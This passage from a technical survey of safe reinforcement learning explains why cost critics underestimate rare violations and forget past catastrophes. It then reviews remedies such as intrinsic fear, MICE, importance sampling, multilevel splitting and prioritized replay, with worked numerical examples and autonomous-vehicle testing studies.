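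The bias also accumulates because each estimate becomes part of the target for the state before it. If every update lowers the next state's value by b and episodes are long, the total error can approach γb/(1 − γ), which is 99b for γ = 0.99. In Thrun and Schwartz's simulations, a robot with five possible movements completely failed to learn to reach a goal with γ = 0.98. With one type of network, the learned values exceeded their targets by 10 or more, although the highest possible reward was 1.

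One suggested way to reduce the bias is to give observed rewards more weight and estimates less. This helps less with rare costs, because the observed cost is 0 in almost every episode.

### How the policy finds the critic's mistakes

Most cost critics don't take an explicit minimum over actions. They estimate the cost of whatever the policy does next. But the policy has itself learned to choose actions with low estimated costs, which has a similar effect. Gao, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Controlling Underestimation Bias in Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Safe Exploration*, adapt an earlier argument about rewards to show this. Suppose a policy that improves using the true costs arrives at action a, and one that improves using the estimates arrives at action â. Then, on average,

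Q̂(â) ≤ Q̂(a) ≤ Q(a) ≤ Q(â)

The outer inequalities hold because each policy does better by its own measure. The middle one is the assumption that the critic doesn't overestimate the cost of a on average. If it holds, the critic underestimates the cost of what the agent actually does. The chain of inequalities can fail if the critic has a strong enough upward bias, which is why many remedies deliberately raise the estimates.

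A fixed threshold also selects for underestimates. Suppose 100 actions each have a true risk of 0.02, the noise is the same as before, and a rule blocks any action with an estimated risk above 0.01. A perfect critic would block all of them, but the noisy critic permits about 16, with an average estimated risk of about 0.005, a quarter of their true risk. The critic's errors still average zero across all 100 actions, but the agent takes only actions whose risk the critic has underestimated. If risky actions also bring more reward, as shortcuts often do, the agent has a further reason to choose them.

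When costs are frequent, such mistakes don't last long, because the agent takes the action, incurs the cost, and raises its estimate. An action with a violation risk of 0.02 causes a violation after 50 attempts on average, but one with a risk of 0.0001 takes 10,000, and each safe attempt in the meantime lowers the estimate further. An overestimate can last even longer, because the agent avoids the action and never collects the data that would correct the estimate.

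In offline reinforcement learning, the agent has only a fixed dataset, so it cannot correct the critic by trying actions out. Guo, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *Reward-Safety Balance in Offline Safe RL via Diffusion Regularization*, therefore keep the learned policy close to the behavior in the data, where the critic's estimates have some evidence behind them. Online data can have a similar gap. *How to Train Your Latent Control Barrier Function* (2025) describes a robot that handles a bag, with a critic trained on the actions of a cautious safety policy. That policy may never grasp the bag, so the critic learns almost nothing about dragging it across the table, the kind of action it has to evaluate once the robot is in use.

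Temporal difference learning then spreads a mistake to earlier states. Suppose a critic has learned the robot's slip probabilities correctly in states 1 to 3 but estimates the risk in state 4 as 0.01 instead of 0.1. The estimates for states 3, 2 and 1 become 0.001, 0.0001 and 0.00001, all ten times too low. The absolute error shrinks with each step back from the fall, but the relative error stays the same.

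More recent measurements on tasks with sparse costs fit this account, at least early in training. Li, Kooij and Spaan (2026), in *Off-Policy Safe Reinforcement Learning with Constrained Optimistic Exploration*, trained agents on five navigation tasks with a cost limit of 10 per episode. Early in training, the critics underestimated costs and the agents exceeded the limit. Changing how the agents explored made little difference, so Li and colleagues concluded that underestimation was the main bottleneck. The bias of their own method approached zero as training went on, while the other methods they tested were unstable or ended up too cautious. Critics can therefore stop underestimating costs when an agent keeps running into hazards, but an agent with very rare violations may never get past the early phase.

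### Violations that drop out of the data

A critic can also lose an accurate estimate. A replay buffer has limited space, so new transitions replace old ones. If a robot falls once in 10,000 episodes of 1,000 steps, a buffer of one million transitions contains no fall about 90% of the time. The critic then trains only on safe outcomes. The same weights produce the estimates for all states, so this training also changes the estimates for dangerous states that the robot no longer visits. Without falls in the buffer to correct them, those estimates can drift toward zero.

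*Combating Reinforcement Learning's Sisyphean Curse with Intrinsic Fear* (Lipton, Azizzadenesheli and colleagues, 2016) gave an early demonstration of this with deep Q-networks (DQNs), neural networks trained by Q-learning. In its test environment, Adventure Seeker, the state is the player's position on a hill, a number between 0 and 1. Each action moves the player left or right by 0.01, plus random noise of about the same size. The reward at each step equals the position, so the player gets more reward higher on the hill, but a player who goes past either edge falls off and the episode ends.

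The simple solution is to move right when below some height and left when above it. The DQN quickly found a good policy and stopped falling. With further training, it started always moving right, because higher positions bring more reward and the network no longer had recent falls to learn from. On Cart-Pole, a standard task in which a cart balances a pole, the DQN settled into a constant rate of failure. Lipton and colleagues point out that a large penalty for catastrophes doesn't solve this, because the penalty leaves the replay buffer together with the catastrophe. A table with one entry per state doesn't have this problem, since updating one entry doesn't change the others.

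These agents had no cost critic and learned to avoid falls only through lost reward, so the experiments show forgetting in a reward critic. But a cost critic that trains from the same kind of buffer is subject to the same loss of data.

The proposed remedy, *intrinsic fear*, adds a second network F that predicts whether a catastrophe will follow within a certain number of steps, called the fear radius. After each catastrophe, the agent stores the states within this radius in a danger buffer and the earlier states of the episode in a safe buffer. The danger buffer can keep every example because catastrophes are infrequent. Each training batch for F is half danger states, labeled 1, and half safe states, labeled 0. The agent then subtracts λF(s′) from the DQN's usual training target, where s′ is the next state and λ sets the strength of the penalty.

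Because F is trained on equal shares of dangerous and safe states, its output isn't a true probability. If only one state in 1,000 is dangerous, an output of 0.5 corresponds to a real probability of about 0.001. This errs on the safe side when the output is used as a penalty, but comparing it with a fixed risk limit would require a correction.

On Adventure Seeker, all agents with intrinsic fear stopped falling within 14 runs. On Cart-Pole, the results depended on the fear radius. With a radius of 5 steps, some agents survived for millions of steps and others kept failing, because F sometimes detected the danger too late to save the pole. Lipton and colleagues used 20 steps instead. Sampling catastrophes more often without the fear network did no better than the plain DQN. Intrinsic fear increased the reward in all three Atari games, where losing a life counted as a catastrophe. The agent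 also lost fewer lives in *Asteroids*, but in *Seaquest* it lost them about as often as before.

A theorem limits how much the penalty can reduce performance. If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and the best policy spends at most a share ε of its time in danger states, then an agent with a perfect fear network loses at most λε in average reward. With the λ of 40 from Adventure Seeker and ε = 0.001, the loss is at most 0.04. Once ε reaches 0.025, the bound covers the whole range of rewards and guarantees nothing. The theorem is therefore useful for tasks where good behavior stays well away from danger, but of little use for a robot that has to work near a ledge.

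Recent work still reports this problem. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Receding-Horizon Safety Critic and Differentiable Action Shields*, Ju, Peters and Arenz (2026) explain that they store unsafe examples separately when training walking robots because failures are otherwise forgotten. *Safe Continual Reinforcement Learning in Non-stationary Environments* (2026) found high levels of forgetting in current safe algorithms when the environment changes during training. Methods designed to prevent forgetting did forget less, but they incurred higher total costs, so remembering earlier experience is not enough without a constraint that uses it.

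### Why the same error does less harm in a reward critic

Reward critics make large errors too, and agents often learn well in spite of them. If a critic rates every action 5 points too low, the best action still comes out on top. Wu and colleagues explain that reward estimates can be far from the truth and still improve the policy, as long as they put the actions in the right order. A cost estimate has to be correct in absolute terms because the algorithm compares it with a fixed budget. In its simplest form, the Lagrange multiplier λ (here the weight on the cost, not Lipton's penalty) changes according to

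λ ← max(0, λ + η(estimated cost − d))

where d is the budget and η a small step size. Suppose the budget is 25, the true cost is 30 and the critic's estimate is 20. The multiplier should rise by 5η, but it falls by 5η. The agent then gives less weight to safety while it is over its budget, and this continues until the multiplier reaches zero or the estimate changes.

Decisions about single actions have the same weakness. A critic whose estimates are all 20 times too low still ranks the robot's four states correctly by risk. But if the robot may walk on only when the estimated risk is at most 0.01, it will walk on in state 4, where the estimate is 0.005 and the true risk is 0.1.

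On-policy methods are less exposed to this problem. They collect new episodes with the current policy for every update, so they can adjust the multiplier using the measured cost of those episodes instead of the critic's estimate. The critic then matters only through the cost advantage, c + γV(s′) − V(s), where a uniform error nearly cancels. If all values are too low by b, the advantage changes by (1 − γ)b, or 1% of b when γ = 0.99. But if the critic underestimates only the dangerous state s′, the advantage is too low by almost all of b, and entering the state looks much safer than it is. Imbalanced data and forgetting cause this kind of uneven error. The measured cost also helps little when violations are very rare, because it is zero in most updates.

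### Adding cost near remembered violations

Gao and colleagues designed their method, MICE (memory-driven intrinsic cost estimation), mainly to reduce underestimation. They first measured the bias of two on-policy algorithms. Constrained policy optimization (CPO) limits how far the policy can move in each update, and PID Lagrangian adjusts the multiplier with a feedback controller that responds to current and past excess costs and to rising costs. At various points in training, they compared the critic's estimates with the average discounted cost of 1,000 episodes under the current policy. Both algorithms consistently and significantly underestimated the cost across several environments.

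MICE keeps a memory of states where the agent incurred a cost, and it adds an artificial cost, the intrinsic cost, to states that resemble them. To make comparisons cheap, it first compresses each state s into a shorter vector f(s) with a fixed random projection, which approximately preserves distances. The intrinsic cost is

c_I(s) = √( Σ ξ / (‖f(s) − f(m)‖² + ξ) )

where the sum runs over the ten remembered states m closest to s, and ξ = 0.001. Each term is 1 if the two states are identical and falls quickly as they move apart. If all ten neighbors coincide with s, the intrinsic cost is 3.2. At a distance of 0.1 it is about 0.95, and at a distance of 1 it is about 0.1. MICE then normalizes these values and trains the critic toward

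c + βc_I + γQ(s′, a′)

The factor β controls how much intrinsic cost the critic receives. After the n-th update, MICE sets it to

β′ = max{γⁿ(β − α(Qₙ − Q*)/c_I), 0}

where α is the step size, Qₙ the current estimate and Q* the true value. If the estimate is too low, Qₙ − Q* is negative and β can rise. If it is too high, β falls. The factor γⁿ makes the intrinsic cost fade as training continues, and the proof that the estimates converge to the true values relies on this. With γ = 0.99, the factor is 0.37 after 100 updates and 0.00004 after 1,000, so the extra caution is temporary.

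Gao and colleagues ran experiments on four navigation tasks and four running tasks with a speed limit. They trained each agent for 10 million steps with a cost limit of 25 per episode and repeated every run with six random seeds. On the navigation tasks, MICE exceeded the limit much less than the other methods and earned similar or higher rewards. On the running tasks, it stayed within the limit throughout training. Its estimates were also closer to the 1,000-episode averages, and the remaining bias approached zero. A common way to counter the bias from noisy minimization is to train two critics and use the higher estimate. This reduced the underestimation but didn't eliminate it, which Gao and colleagues attribute to correlated errors in the two networks.

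To check whether MICE works simply by making the critic more cautious, one experiment replaced the intrinsic cost with a constant of 3, 5 or 15. All three constants lowered the reward, and the agent violated the constraint more often with 5 than with 3. A constant raises the estimated cost of every state, dangerous or not, so it gives the agent no reason to avoid a hazard. The benefit of MICE therefore seems to come from which states it adds the cost to.

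It is less clear that noisy minimization caused the bias. Gao and colleagues derive the underestimation from a minimum over Q-values, but their published algorithm fits a network for V(s) to the costs observed under the current policy, and this step contains no minimum. Lag could also explain the bias, since a critic that starts near zero will fall behind the true costs while the agent learns to move faster and hits more obstacles. The measurements establish that the bias exists in these tasks, but not what causes it.

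A more serious difficulty for rare violations is that the formula for β uses the true value Q*, which is unknown. MICE makes a Monte Carlo estimate of Q* from the discounted costs of episodes sampled with the current policy. This works in these benchmarks because an agent near the limit commits about 25,000 unsafe acts in 1,000 episodes. The robot that falls once in 10,000 episodes has no falls in 90% of 1,000-episode samples. Suppose its critic estimates the risk in state 1 at 0.00005, half the true value. In the samples without a fall, the estimate of Q* is 0, so the critic's estimate appears too high and MICE reduces β. A sample with a fall increases β strongly, but only after the fall has happened.

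The memory has the same limitation. It stores unsafe states from the previous round of episodes, which keeps it relevant to the current policy but leaves it empty after a round without violations. The test for bias also stops working, because the average observed cost over 1,000 episodes is usually zero, which makes any positive estimate look too high. For domains where unsafe experience is expensive, such as driving, Gao and colleagues propose filling the memory from existing datasets. This would identify dangerous states for the critic, but MICE would still need an estimate of the true risk to set how much cost to add there.

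## Importance sampling in a simulator

Researchers can use a simulator to estimate the true risk, because they can cause as many simulated violations as they like. But if violations are more common in the simulator than in reality, counting them overestimates their probability. Importance sampling draws episodes from an altered distribution, called the proposal distribution, in which violations are more common, then weights each episode to correct for the change.

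### The estimator and its weights

Let τ be a complete episode, p(τ) its probability in normal operation and q(τ) its probability under the proposal. F(τ) is 1 if the episode contains a violation and 0 otherwise. The true failure probability μ is the sum of p(τ)F(τ) over all possible episodes, and multiplying and dividing by q(τ) doesn't change it:

μ = Σ p(τ)F(τ) = Σ q(τ) · [p(τ)/q(τ)] · F(τ)

The last expression is an average over episodes from the proposal. A tester can therefore run n episodes under q and calculate

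μ̂ = (1/n) Σ w(τᵢ)F(τᵢ), where w(τ) = p(τ)/q(τ)

This estimate is correct on average as long as every possible episode with a violation has some chance of occurring under q. The probability of an episode is a product over its steps, so computing the weight requires only the factors that the proposal changes. The others appear in both p and q and cancel.

Suppose the simulator raises the four-state robot's slip probability from 0.1 to 0.5. The robot then falls in 0.5⁴ = 6.25% of episodes, and each fall has a weight of (0.1/0.5)⁴ = 0.0016. The average over all episodes is 0.0625 × 0.0016 = 0.0001, the true probability μ. The average square is 0.0625 × 0.0016², which is 16 times μ², so the relative variance is 15/n, compared with 9,999/n for ordinary Monte Carlo. Reaching a relative error of 10% takes 1,500 episodes instead of about a million.

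Those 1,500 episodes contain about 94 falls, nearly as many as the million did. Importance sampling produces falls in far fewer episodes, but a precise estimate still needs just as many falls. About 190 of the episodes reach state 4, so the relative error is also 10% or less in each of the other three states.

### Why the ideal proposal requires the answer

Raising the slip probability further helps even more. At 0.9 the relative variance is about 0.52/n. At 1, every episode ends in a fall with a weight of 0.1⁴ = 0.0001, so a single episode gives the exact answer. The general form of this zero-variance proposal is

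q*(τ) = p(τ)F(τ)/μ

The ideal sampling distribution draws only episodes with a violation, in proportion to how often they really occur. Each sampled episode then contributes exactly μ, the probability of a violation. But the formula for this distribution includes μ, which is what the tester wants to know.

Building the proposal one step at a time doesn't avoid the problem. Corso, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *A Deep Reinforcement Learning Approach to Rare Event Estimation*, give the ideal probability of a random disturbance x in state s, assuming that s and x together determine the next state:

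q*(x | s) = p(x | s) · Q(s, x)/V(s)

Here Q(s, x) is the probability of a violation after the disturbance and V(s) is the probability before it. The ideal probability of proposing a slip in state 1 is 0.1 × 0.001/0.0001 = 1, which is obvious because a fall requires every slip. But suppose a robot is equally likely to turn toward a staircase, where its risk is 0.0003, or a corridor, where it is 0.0001. The ideal proposal sends it to the staircase 75% of the time, and calculating this requires the ratio of the two risks. A perfect cost critic would provide the ideal proposal, but it would also give the violation probability directly, so sampling would be unnecessary.

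An imperfect critic is still useful, because errors in its estimate of the ratio make the proposal less efficient but the weights keep the risk estimate correct on average. Most practical methods therefore alternate between using a rough estimate of the risk to choose a proposal and using the resulting violations to improve that estimate.

### Adjusting the rate of a rare event

Frank and colleagues built such a loop into temporal difference learning. The simulator can replace the true event probability ε(s) with another probability ε̂(s), initially 1/2, but cannot change the normal dynamics f or the rare-event distribution g. Written for costs instead of rewards, the algorithm repeats these steps:

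1. The agent chooses an action with the policy under evaluation.
2. The simulator draws the next state s′ from g with probability ε̂(s), and from f otherwise.
3. The transition receives the weight w = ε(s)/ε̂(s) if the rare event happened, and w = (1 − ε(s))/(1 − ε̂(s)) if it didn't.
4. The algorithm moves V(s) a small fraction of the way toward w(c + γV(s′)). It also adjusts the states visited shortly before.
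5. It updates one of two running averages. T(s) tracks how much rare events contribute to the value of s, using ε(s)(c + γV(s′)). U(s) does the same for normal transitions, with 1 − ε(s) in place of ε(s).
6. It sets ε̂(s) to |T(s)|/(|T(s)| + |U(s)|), but never below a small number δ or above 1 − δ.

The last step sets the event's probability in the simulator to its share of the state's value. Suppose a gust of wind has a probability of 0.0001 and a penalty of 1,000,000, while a normal step leads to penalties of 100. Each contributes about 100 to the expected penalty, so the simulator should produce a gust half the time. A gust then gives a weighted target of 0.0002 × 1,000,000 = 200, and a normal step gives about 2 × 100 = 200. Both targets are approximately equal to the true value, so almost no variance remains. In larger problems some variance remains, because the algorithm cannot change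 which normal transitions occur.

Frank and colleagues first tested their algorithm on random environments in which a rare event had a probability of 0.001 and a reward of about 10,000. They ran ordinary TD for 2,300 steps for every step of their algorithm, enough for a 90% chance that the event would occur at least once. TD's average error over 70 runs was still larger. The new algorithm did almost as well as an older one that works only if every transition probability is known and can be controlled.

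They also evaluated a policy that builds a telecommunications network between ten cities. The network has nine links and no spare routes, so any broken link disconnects part of it and causes heavy penalties. The probability of a failure on a given day was 0.00896, and the algorithm raised it to 0.155. The algorithm's value estimate settled quickly, while TD's fluctuated widely and took much longer to reach the same value. However, even at the true rate, a simulated ten-year episode has about 33 days with a failure, so the experiment is better evidence about heavily penalized events than about very rare ones.

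The algorithm relies on knowing ε(s), the rate of rare events in state s. If the assumed rate is ten times too low, the estimated contribution of rare events is also ten times too low, however long the simulation runs. Weather records might provide the rate for gusts, but a system that has never failed has no such record. The paper's definition of rare events also requires them to be independent of the agent's actions.

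### Learning from weaker versions of the agent

Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018), in *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, dropped both assumptions by changing only the starting conditions. They tested agents on a simulated race track, where a failure was a collision with a wall, and on a simulated humanoid that had to stand without falling. The tester chose the track's shape or the humanoid's initial pose. A neural network predicted the probability f(x) of a failure from each start x, so it was a cost critic for starting conditions.

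If p(x) is the normal probability of a start and q(x) its probability under the proposal, the average square of the weighted outcome is

Σ p(x)²f(x)/q(x)

This is smallest when q(x) is proportional to p(x)√f(x). The square root appears because the start doesn't fully determine the outcome. If it did, f(x) would always be 0 or 1, the square root would change nothing, and the formula would give the ideal proposal from before. If two starts are equally likely under p but one is 100 times as likely to fail, the best proposal samples that one only ten times as often. Sampling it 100 times as often would leave too few episodes for the many starts with a lower risk.

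To draw from this proposal, the tester picks a start from the normal distribution, accepts it with probability √f(x), and otherwise picks again. Rejected starts add almost no computing time because the network is much faster than the simulator.

Training the predictor is harder. At the median, the final humanoid agent fell once in about 110,000 episodes. Its entire training took fewer than 300,000 episodes, so a dataset of that size would contain only about three falls. Uesato and colleagues therefore trained the predictor on data from earlier versions of the agent, which fell more often. The network's inputs are the start, the training stage and the amount of random exploration. The predictor only has to get the relative risks of different starts right. If every start was 50 times riskier for the earlier agents, the predictions would all be 50 times too high, but that factor cancels when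 the tester normalizes the proposal.

To search for a failure, they drew 1,000 starting conditions for driving or 10,000 for the humanoid, ran an episode from the one with the highest predicted risk, and repeated this until the agent failed. To estimate the failure rate, they used the square-root proposal and counted the episodes needed to get within a factor of three of the true rate with 95% probability.

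| | Driving | Humanoid |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Episodes to find a failure, random starts (median of five agents) | 1,000 | 110,000 |
| Episodes to find a failure, with the predictor (median) | 5 | 33 |
| Median reduction in episodes | 198 times | 3,100 times |
| Episodes to estimate the failure rate, random starts | 11,000 | 510,000 |
| Episodes to estimate the failure rate, with the predictor | 750 | 15,000 |

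The saving is much smaller for estimating the failure rate, at about 14 times for driving and 34 times for the humanoid. This is because the estimate has to cover every kind of failure, while a search can succeed by finding the same kind every time. The search on the humanoid was 61 times faster when measured in hours, including the 70 minutes spent training the predictor.

The estimates also helped choose between agents. Of 50 versions of the humanoid agent, 36 never failed in the random tests, so the tests could not rank those 36. The version selected using the predictor-based estimates was more than three times as reliable as the one selected by random testing. Reliability went up and down during training, so the selected version was not simply the latest one.

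Uesato and colleagues acknowledge that data from weaker agents are insufficient for this approach when the final agent fails in new ways. The predictor rates the new dangerous starts as safe, so the tester rarely tries them and the estimated failure rate tends to be too low. There is some reason to expect this, since training removes the failures that occur during it, and those are the ones the predictor learned from. A similar problem affected a simpler search, which reran the starts that had caused failures in training. It usually beat random testing on the humanoid, but it found no failures for one agent, which had learned to handle those starts and still failed from others.

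Uesato and colleagues suggest two protections. For the humanoid, their predictor compares each start with those in the training data and assigns a higher risk if none are similar. A tester can also run random tests in parallel, which at most doubles the amount of testing. But random tests would reveal a new kind of failure only if it were common enough to appear in them.

### Weights over long episodes

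Many accidents depend on what happens during an episode, such as the behavior of another driver, and not only on how it starts. A proposal can change these events too, but every change adds a factor to the weight. Suppose the robot walks across flat ground before reaching state 1. Slips there are harmless, but the simulator also raises their probability from 0.1 to 0.5. Each such step multiplies the average squared weight by

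0.1²/0.5 + 0.9²/0.5 = 1.64

Importance sampling is hardly better than Monte Carlo after 13 harmless steps, and after 20 its variance is about 30 times higher. The estimate is still correct on average, but a few episodes with enormous weights dominate it.

Delecki, Katz and Kochenderfer (2024), in *Failure Probability Estimation for Black-Box Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Importance Sampling Proposals*, describe the variance as growing roughly exponentially with the number of random inputs. In their method, a neural network outputs a proposal distribution over disturbances for each state, so it can change only the disturbances that matter. Training brings this proposal closer to the distribution of disturbances that lead to failure. They call this a "chicken-and-egg problem", because training needs examples of failures that only a good proposal can produce. They therefore soften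 the definition of failure so that near misses partly count. On four simulated systems, the method gave more accurate estimates than Monte Carlo and earlier importance sampling methods.

To get their first examples, Corso and colleagues rank the episodes in each batch by how close they came to failure and treat the worst fraction as failures. They then adjust the proposal to make such episodes more common and repeat the process, tightening the threshold until only actual failures count. This extends the cross-entropy method, an established way of adapting a proposal, to decisions at every step.

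Xu, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Scalable Safety-Critical Policy Evaluation with Accelerated Rare Event Sampling*, stayed closer to Frank's algorithm. They let an adversary control the environment, for example by driving the other car at an intersection. After each step, the method updates the estimated risk with a weighted TD target, then makes the adversary's move more likely if the risk is higher after the move than before it. The tester needs to know how often real drivers make each move, but not the overall crash rate.

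In the hardest test, a car turning left had a crash probability of 1.7 in a million. Monte Carlo would need about 1.76 million episodes for a 95% chance of seeing at least one crash. Under the adversary, about three quarters of episodes ended in a crash, and the estimate settled after about 1,000 episodes. But over five runs, the estimates averaged about 2.8 in a million, with a standard deviation larger than the true probability. A version of the method that divided the continuous states into a grid overestimated the risk more than a thousandfold.

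### Precise estimates that miss a way to fail

The most dangerous error in importance sampling is hard to see in the results. Suppose the robot works in two rooms, A and B, each with its own four states, and normally starts half its episodes in each room. Its failure probability is still 0.0001, and half of the falls happen in room B. The tester knows only about falls in room A, so the proposal starts the robot there in 999 of 1,000 episodes and raises that room's slip probability to 0.5, but leaves the slip probability in room B unchanged.

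In 1,500 episodes, the robot falls about 94 times in room A and almost certainly never in room B. The estimate is about 0.00005, half the true value, yet the relative error calculated from the spread of the sampled weights is only 10%. The formula is still correct on average because a fall in room B, if it occurred, would have a weight of 500. That large weight makes the true relative variance about 2.5 million/n, or 250 times that of Monte Carlo.

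Corso and colleagues observed this when they estimated how often a controller lets an inverted pendulum fall. It fell about twice in 100,000 episodes, either to the left or to the right. With a single proposal and continuous disturbances, their best-performing algorithm's estimates were 51% too low on average over ten trials, with a standard deviation of only 2 percentage points. The proposal had usually found only one direction. With two proposals, each could specialize in one side, and the average error dropped to 10%. This works if the tester uses enough proposals and each finds a different way to fail, but nobody knows in advance how many ways there are.

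In driving tests by Xu and colleagues, a version of the cross-entropy method produced crashes more often than their own method did, but its estimate of the crash probability was almost zero and hardly varied between runs. They suspect that the cross-entropy version had concentrated on a subset of the possible crashes. A high rate of simulated failures therefore isn't evidence that the estimate is good.

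Choi and Glynn (2025), in *Logarithmic Accuracy in Importance Sampling via Large Deviations*, explain why these results look convincing. With a poor proposal and too few samples, the estimate is either zero or close to the probability of a smaller event that includes only the failures the proposal reaches. The number of samples needed to avoid this error grows exponentially with the relative entropy between real failures and the proposal, which measures how badly the proposal represents those failures. A tester who hasn't seen the missing failures can't calculate this relative entropy.

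The usual check is whether the estimated variance is low, which is necessary for an accurate result but not sufficient. Chatterjee and Diaconis (2015), in *The sample size required in importance sampling*, proved that an estimate is likely to pass this check by the time the sample reaches a size that depends only on the chosen tolerance, even when the problem needs an exponentially larger sample.

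Defensive sampling limits the damage by mixing some normal episodes into the proposal. If 10% of episodes are normal, no weight can exceed 10. *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (2026) uses this safeguard when estimating the failure rates of language models with adaptive proposals. In the two-room example, it reduces the relative variance from 2.5 million/n to about 49,000/n. But the tester would need about 200,000 episodes to see one fall in room B on average, so an estimate from 1,500 episodes would still be about half the true value. Corso and colleagues found no improvement from defensive sampling, possibly because the normal episodes never contained a failure. *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets* (2026) instead proposes an estimator with a guarantee for a finite number of samples. Such guarantees generally require a limit on the size of the weights,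 which is difficult to establish without a safeguard like defensive sampling if the proposal misses a way to fail.

### Restarting from near misses

Multilevel splitting produces more failures without changing any probabilities. It writes a rare event as a series of less rare ones. If L₁, L₂ and so on are increasingly strict thresholds for how close an episode comes to failure, then

μ = P(reach L₁) × P(reach L₂ | reached L₁) × … × P(fail | reached the last threshold)

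The tester runs a batch of simulations, discards the safest, and replaces them with copies of the ones that came closest to failure. *Adaptive Splitting of Reusable Temporal Monitors for Rare Traffic Violations* (2024) copies each near miss up to the moment it crossed the current danger threshold, then simulates the rest of the run with new random events. This repeats with a stricter threshold each time. If half of the simulations survive each stage, reaching an event with a probability of 0.0001 takes about 13 stages.

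For the four-state robot, the thresholds are the states themselves. Starting the same number of simulations in each state gives the same precision as TD with evenly spread data. Splitting can produce such data when the simulator can save and restore its state. The relative variance of splitting grows roughly in proportion to log(1/μ), compared with 1/μ for Monte Carlo.

Splitting depends on a good measure of danger. A 0-or-1 cost provides no intermediate thresholds, and if a catastrophe comes without warning, splitting can't approach it gradually. Like other methods, it can also miss a kind of failure if too few simulations survive to represent it. *Efficient rare event estimation for multimodal and high-dimensional system reliability* (2025) compared several adaptive methods on problems with more than one failure region. Two of the methods gave biased estimates, and the bias tended to grow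 with fewer samples and rarer failures.

Norden, O'Kelly and Sinha (2019), in *Efficient Black-box Assessment of Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, used splitting to test OpenPilot, Comma AI's driver-assistance system. They simulated ten seconds of highway driving among five other vehicles in varying weather. They measured danger by the time to collision, which is how soon two vehicles would collide if they kept moving as they were. They counted a value below 0.1 seconds as a failure, whether or not the vehicles touched.

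The failure rate was about one in 10,000 simulations, or one in 1,250 miles. Splitting reduced the variance up to tenfold compared with Monte Carlo, but was less efficient for events more common than about one in 1,000. Norden and colleagues then trained a generative model on the failures and used it as a proposal for importance sampling, which reduced the variance about a hundredfold. Many of the failures involved direct sunlight or heavy rain. In one crash, the vision system correctly output very high uncertainty about the car ahead, but the planning system wasn't cautious enough and accelerated into the car.

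The rate of one in 1,250 miles applies to a simulator that left out radar, which most cars with OpenPilot had, and the system that checks whether the driver is paying attention. Norden and colleagues stress that no search method can correct for unrealistic graphics or human behavior. Importance sampling and splitting remove most of the error from having too few samples, but they estimate the simulator's failure rate, and more samples won't bring that closer to the rate on the road.

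### Rare-event tests of automated driving

In *"Curse of rarity" for autonomous vehicles*, Liu and Feng (2022) argue that the main obstacle to safe automated driving is the combination of rare critical events and a very large number of possible traffic situations. As driving systems improve, failures also become harder to find in simulation.

*Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles* (Warner, Eddy and colleagues, 2026) tests the planning software of a commercial self-driving truck. In the simulation, a car cuts in front of the truck while random noise distorts the truck's estimate of the car's position. The truck had no collisions in 2,000 Monte Carlo runs. By the rule of three, this shows only that the collision rate is probably below 0.15%.

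Warner and colleagues then tried two learned methods, training each for 1,000 episodes and evaluating it for 300. Adaptive stress testing uses reinforcement learning to find probable noise that leads to a collision. It caused a collision in 94.6% of the evaluation runs, but the collisions all followed a similar pattern. Diffusion-based failure sampling repeatedly trains a generative model on the most dangerous 30% of its samples. It caused only nine collisions, but they were more varied, and the noise in them was much more probable. In four of them, the truck could no longer have braked in time, and the researchers attribute the other five to the planner.

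These results are useful for fixing the planner, but they don't provide the truck's actual collision rate. Nine collisions out of 300 is the unweighted rate under the learned proposal. Warner and colleagues also chose the noise as an upper limit on the errors an acceptable sensor may make, rather than measuring the truck's sensors, so even a correctly weighted rate would describe the worst permitted sensor.

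Simulated failures can also be used to train a predictor that works in any state, as a cost critic must. Bai, Yang and colleagues (2024) did this for a simulated lunar lander and a two-legged walker in *Accurately Predicting Probabilities of Safety-Critical Rare Events for Intelligent Systems*, with more than 10,000 uncritical samples for every critical one. They first trained a network to filter out the obviously safe samples, then trained a classifier to separate the remaining critical and uncritical samples. They refined the classifier by TD learning, using only episodes that ended in a critical event. For the lander, the refined classifier correctly identified 99.18% of critical samples and 99.06% of uncritical ones.

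At a ratio of 12,600 to one, this still means about 120 false alarms for every critical sample it catches. For the walker, which was harder to predict, it means about 1,400. An agent that stopped at every alarm would get little done, but a tester could use the same predictor to choose where to start simulations. Critical samples are about 100 times as common among those it flags for the lander as in the full data, so simulations started there would produce violations much sooner. The tester would also have to start some simulations from unflagged states, because the predictor missed about 0.8% of critical samples for the lander and 7% for the walker.

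## Prioritized replay and separate memories of violations

A simulator can produce more violations, but an agent that learns from real experience has only the ones in its replay buffer. It can still choose how often to train on them. Ordinary replay picks stored transitions uniformly at random, so when violations are rare, few batches contain one.

### Replaying surprising transitions

Schaul, Quan and colleagues (2015), in *Prioritized Experience Replay*, proposed replaying transitions more often if the critic predicts them badly. The measure is the TD error δ, which for a cost critic is c + γV(s′) − V(s). Each stored transition i gets a priority pᵢ = |δᵢ| + ε, where the small constant ε keeps every transition in use. The probability of replaying it is

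P(i) = pᵢ^α / Σ pₖ^α

With α = 0 replay is uniform, and a higher α concentrates it on large errors. Since this changes how often the critic sees each outcome, the method multiplies each update by a weight

wᵢ = (1 / (N · P(i)))^β

where N is the number of stored transitions. It then divides all weights by the largest one, so that they only ever shrink an update. With β = 1 the weights fully cancel the oversampling. Schaul and colleagues used α = 0.6 and raised β from 0.4 to 1 over the course of training, reasoning that a small bias does little harm while the estimates are still changing quickly.

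Suppose a buffer of 10,000 transitions contains one violation with an error of 1, and all other transitions have errors of 0.001. With α = 0.6, the agent replays the violation 63 times as often as it would under uniform replay. About 80% of batches of 256 transitions then contain the violation, compared with fewer than 3% under uniform replay.

On Atari games, prioritized replay improved a deep Q-network's score in 41 of 49 games and raised its median score from 48% to 106% of human performance. *Freshness-Aware Prioritized Experience Replay for LLM/VLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) builds on the formula to train language models. But Schaul and colleagues describe their test environments as nearly deterministic and warn that the TD error can be a poor guide when outcomes are noisy. Violations often depend on chance. Even a perfect critic has an error of 0.9 whenever the four-state robot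 falls from state 4, so the priority of that fall stays high.

### Why replaying unlucky outcomes biases the critic

Fujimoto, Meger and Precup (2020), in *An Equivalence between Loss Functions and Non-Uniform Sampling in Experience Replay*, worked out what a critic learns from prioritized data. Training on squared errors with prioritized replay has the same average effect as uniform replay with the loss

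|δ|^(2 + α − αβ)

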